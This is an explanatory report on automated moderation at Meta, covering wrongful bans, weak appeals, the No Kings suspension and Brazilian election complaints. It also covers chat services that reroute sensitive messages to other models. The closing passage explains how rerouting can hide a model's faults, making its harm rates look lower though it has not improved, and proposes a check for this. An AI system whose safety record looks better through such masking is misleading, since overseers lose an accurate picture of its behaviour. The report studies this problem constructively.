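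In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that covered the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged Hanson's accounts for fraud, rejected an appeal a week later and allowed no further review. Another user, Athenia Rodney, had accounts taken over by hackers and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. Banning a hacked account may stop the abuse, but it punishes the victim unless someone finds out who was using the account. Rodney got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

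Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026, one of them 20 years old. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), citing Canadian news reports, says Meta closed the case within minutes of an appeal and never told Ault which rule the Facebook account had broken. Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026) reported that the Board had already raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans in June. SMEX (2026), a digital-rights group, told the Board that Meta's rules don't make clear when the company may disable an account.

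Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. His statement is a fair defence of the new models but not of automatic bans in general, since the older tools were automated too. The improvement is modest. If human reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases, the new models would be wrong in 8.7%, and a million decisions a day would still produce 87,000 mistakes.

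More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The petition doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because people who never lost an account can sign it, and many who did lose one will never hear of it. But when accounts are restored only after reporters intervene, the appeals process is probably missing errors that a person could find.

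By June 2026 language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, takes these figures from the Financial Times and describes several errors during that autumn's elections. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security software had wrongly taken the account down after detecting an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

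Software that monitors activity can misclassify a busy day for a protest movement as an attack. Meta dealt with a similar problem in 2023, when it loosened some automatic limits on frequent posting because use of its platforms surged during the war. This reduced the risk to legitimate users but presumably also let through more spam.

In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring an opponent. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. After the electoral court ordered equal treatment, Meta listed measures including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Prosecutors told the court that Meta hadn't fully complied, and argued that the errors differed between candidates, which weakened the technical explanation. Meta could still promise fast human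 review for a few important accounts, whereas the Colombian cartoon had waited a month after an alert.

### Chat services that switch models

Some chat services also make automatic corrections by changing the model that answers instead of removing what a user wrote. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT messages, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user had chosen. It had said beforehand that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Subscribers who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many of them found warmer, complained that ChatGPT switched models without telling them, even for harmless emotional messages. OpenAI said the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

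Anthropic left a similar choice to the user. When its filters for content related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons interrupted a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, the user could continue with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky.

Switching models message by message can make the service inconsistent. If a conversation scores just below the cut-off on one message and just above it on the next, the user gets answers from two models that respond differently. Keeping the second model for the rest of the conversation would prevent this, but one false alarm would then affect every later answer.

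Rerouting can also hide a model's faults. If GPT-4o handled distress badly and the service sent most messages from distressed users elsewhere, GPT-4o would give fewer harmful answers even though it hadn't improved. A company can check for this more easily than a bank can check its blocked payments. It can have the original model answer a sample of rerouted messages, without showing those answers to users, and ask reviewers to compare them with the answers users received. This test would still not show how users would have reacted to the original model's answers.
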